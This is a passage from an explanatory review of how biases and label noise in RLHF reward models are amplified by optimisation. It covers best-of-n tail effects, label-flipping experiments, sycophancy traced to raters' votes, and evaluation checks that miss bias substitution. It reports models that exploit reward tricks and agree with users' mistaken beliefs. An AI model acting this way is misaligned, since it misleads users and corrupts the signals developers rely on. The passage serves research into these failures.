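| 2 | −0.8 | −0.79 | 1.58 |

A small bias in the reward does little harm, even when it conflicts with quality. Optimisation lowers quality only when quality is negatively correlated with the total reward, which requires the bias to vary more than quality does. This may be rare across all prompts but common for certain kinds, such as questions where the user has stated a false belief and would not welcome a correction.

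Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this rule that doesn't need normal distributions. For each answer, let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Best-of-n makes a feature more common exactly when it is positively correlated with U raised to the power n − 1. As n grows, this power shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends on which answers those are.

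Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that adds 10 to the reward and nothing to quality. The samples in best-of-16 rarely include such an answer, but a thousand draws include at least one 63% of the time. The average gain in quality falls from about 2.0 with 64 draws to 1.2 with a thousand, although the average reward keeps rising.

The tail can also help, as in an example from Shapira and colleagues where weak optimisation increases agreement with a user's mistake and strong optimisation reduces it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the answers agree with the mistake and get a reward of 1. The other half correct it, and one in twenty of these corrections gets a reward of 3 while the rest get 0. If the highest-reward answer is picked from n draws, agreement rises from 50% with one draw to 85% with four, then falls to 67% with sixteen and 20% with sixty-four. A developer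 who tested only one value of n could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Noisy labels carry a different risk, because they weaken the reward without pushing it in any one direction. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested how label errors affect reward models by flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 training pairs. He then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion.

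The reward margin, the average gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers on clean test pairs, halved at a flip rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The flip formula from the noise view predicts a halving at 25% for close pairs, since 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. A smaller margin isn't harmful in itself, because if every reward halves, best-of-n still picks the same answers, and training with half the penalty strength gives the same model.

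Changes in the order of answers matter more. For the smaller model, accuracy barely moved at low flip rates, even though many pairs changed order:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ordered differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy fell so little because many changes cancelled out, with some pairs becoming wrong and others right. Two clean models trained from different random starts would probably also disagree on some pairs, so flipped labels may not explain all of the 11%.

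Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Errors on close pairs are fairly harmless only when fewer than half of those labels are wrong, and in this case all of them were wrong.

The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which depends only on order, was 0.39. Random flips don't favour long answers, so the raters can't be the source of this increase. The model seems to rely more on length when the labels carry little other information.

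In the best-of-n test, Wu drew up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick one, and scored the picks with a clean reward model. The gain over a random answer was 0.335 with clean labels and about zero with half the labels flipped. Every reward model, even the one trained on random labels, gave its own picks higher scores as n grew. Those scores couldn't fall, because the highest of 64 numbers can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The test can't detect any bias the clean model learned from the original raters, because that model was the standard of quality.

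The main experiment used flipped labels to imitate real preference reversals. Raters who reverse their preference when the question changes do so in a particular direction, but the flipped labels had no such direction. The experiment therefore shows how a reward model loses information, but not how optimisation amplifies a bias.

### From raters' votes to sycophancy

The best-studied example of a directional bias is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly human votes favour agreement. An AI judge graded how far each answer sided with the user in three public datasets:

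| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Some of these votes were right because the user's claim was true. On false moral claims, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, but raters in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how each project collected votes, though the prompts and people also differed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may hold the mistaken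 belief themselves.

Optimisation can amplify a 59% preference for answers that agree with the user. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both halves, and agreement adds 0.5 to the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters then choose the agreeing answer 59% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling returns an agreeing answer 71% of the time, and best-of-64 sampling 77%.

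Shapira and colleagues provide the most direct test of this mechanism. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models trained on human votes. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward. Best-of-n sampling made a separate model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original. However, the agreeing and factual answers came from different instructions, so some of the reward gap may reflect an encouraging tone instead of agreement.

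Other evidence suggests that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were small, and AI systems that had been through preference training wrote some of the example answers, so raters could have influenced the models before the preference training stage.

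*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a very different result for one of the three families, OLMo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after preference training. The two studies measured different behaviours, which may explain part of the difference. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models defer to a claim in the prompt even before any fine-tuning, whereas the tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects appears mostly after fine-tuning.

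Both OLMo 3 results provide little evidence about human raters, because AI systems supplied the preference data. AI judges may favour agreement more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three AI judges chose the more flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. None of these studies measures a bias in one set of human votes and then traces it through a reward model to a trained model, so the size of the whole effect remains unknown.

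Optimising against a reward model doesn't always make answers longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. An older, small model picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the longer one and 49.5% when it was the shorter one. The four newer models were 7 to 25 percentage points more accurate when the correct solution was the shorter one. Optimising against these four would probably shorten maths answers, regardless of what length the original raters preferred.

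### Checks that miss the problem

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on votes held out from training. If the same raters supplied both sets of votes, the test shares their bias. In the worked model, a reward that reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly gets the best possible score on this test but still ranks the worse answer higher in 15% of pairs.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, found another failure that the standard test misses. They paired similar questions, such as what RAM and ROM stand for, and checked whether reward models matched each question with its own answer. The models did so 53.6% of the time, close to chance, compared with 82.8% for people. This inconsistency is in the reward models, not the raters. Extra training on such pairs made a reward model much better at matching but hardly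 changed its accuracy on the standard test.

An improvement in the reward that barely shows up on the standard test can still affect users. People preferred the answers of the language model trained against the improved reward in 42.2% of comparisons and the other model's in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The usefulness score rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while factual accuracy stayed about the same.

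Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score on a fixed test set can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another feature. This holds even if the test set includes every answer's true quality. The outcome depends on which answers the optimised model produces, and these may be rare or absent in the test set.

For example, they trained a three-billion-parameter model against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. The penalty didn't change multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who checked only that and length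 would have called the correction a success.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They reviewed 30 published studies of bias corrections, and none reported enough to rule out that the correction had shifted the bias to another feature.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
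|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new votes from the same raters | Severe loss of signal | Biases the raters share, and moderate label noise |
| The reward model's score for its own picks | Nothing about quality | Both noise and bias |
| Comparison with a reward model trained on clean labels | Flipped labels, reliably from a rate of 20% | Biases in the clean labels |
| Answers of known quality | Biases that reverse a known order | What the optimised model will produce |
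| Best-of-n or a short training run, judged independently | Changes in every feature the developer measures | Changes in features nobody measures |

The judge in the last check has to use a different method from the original raters. If people who rate answers one at a time overlook D's slip, a second group rating the optimised model's answers the same way will overlook the same kind of slip and report that the model has improved.
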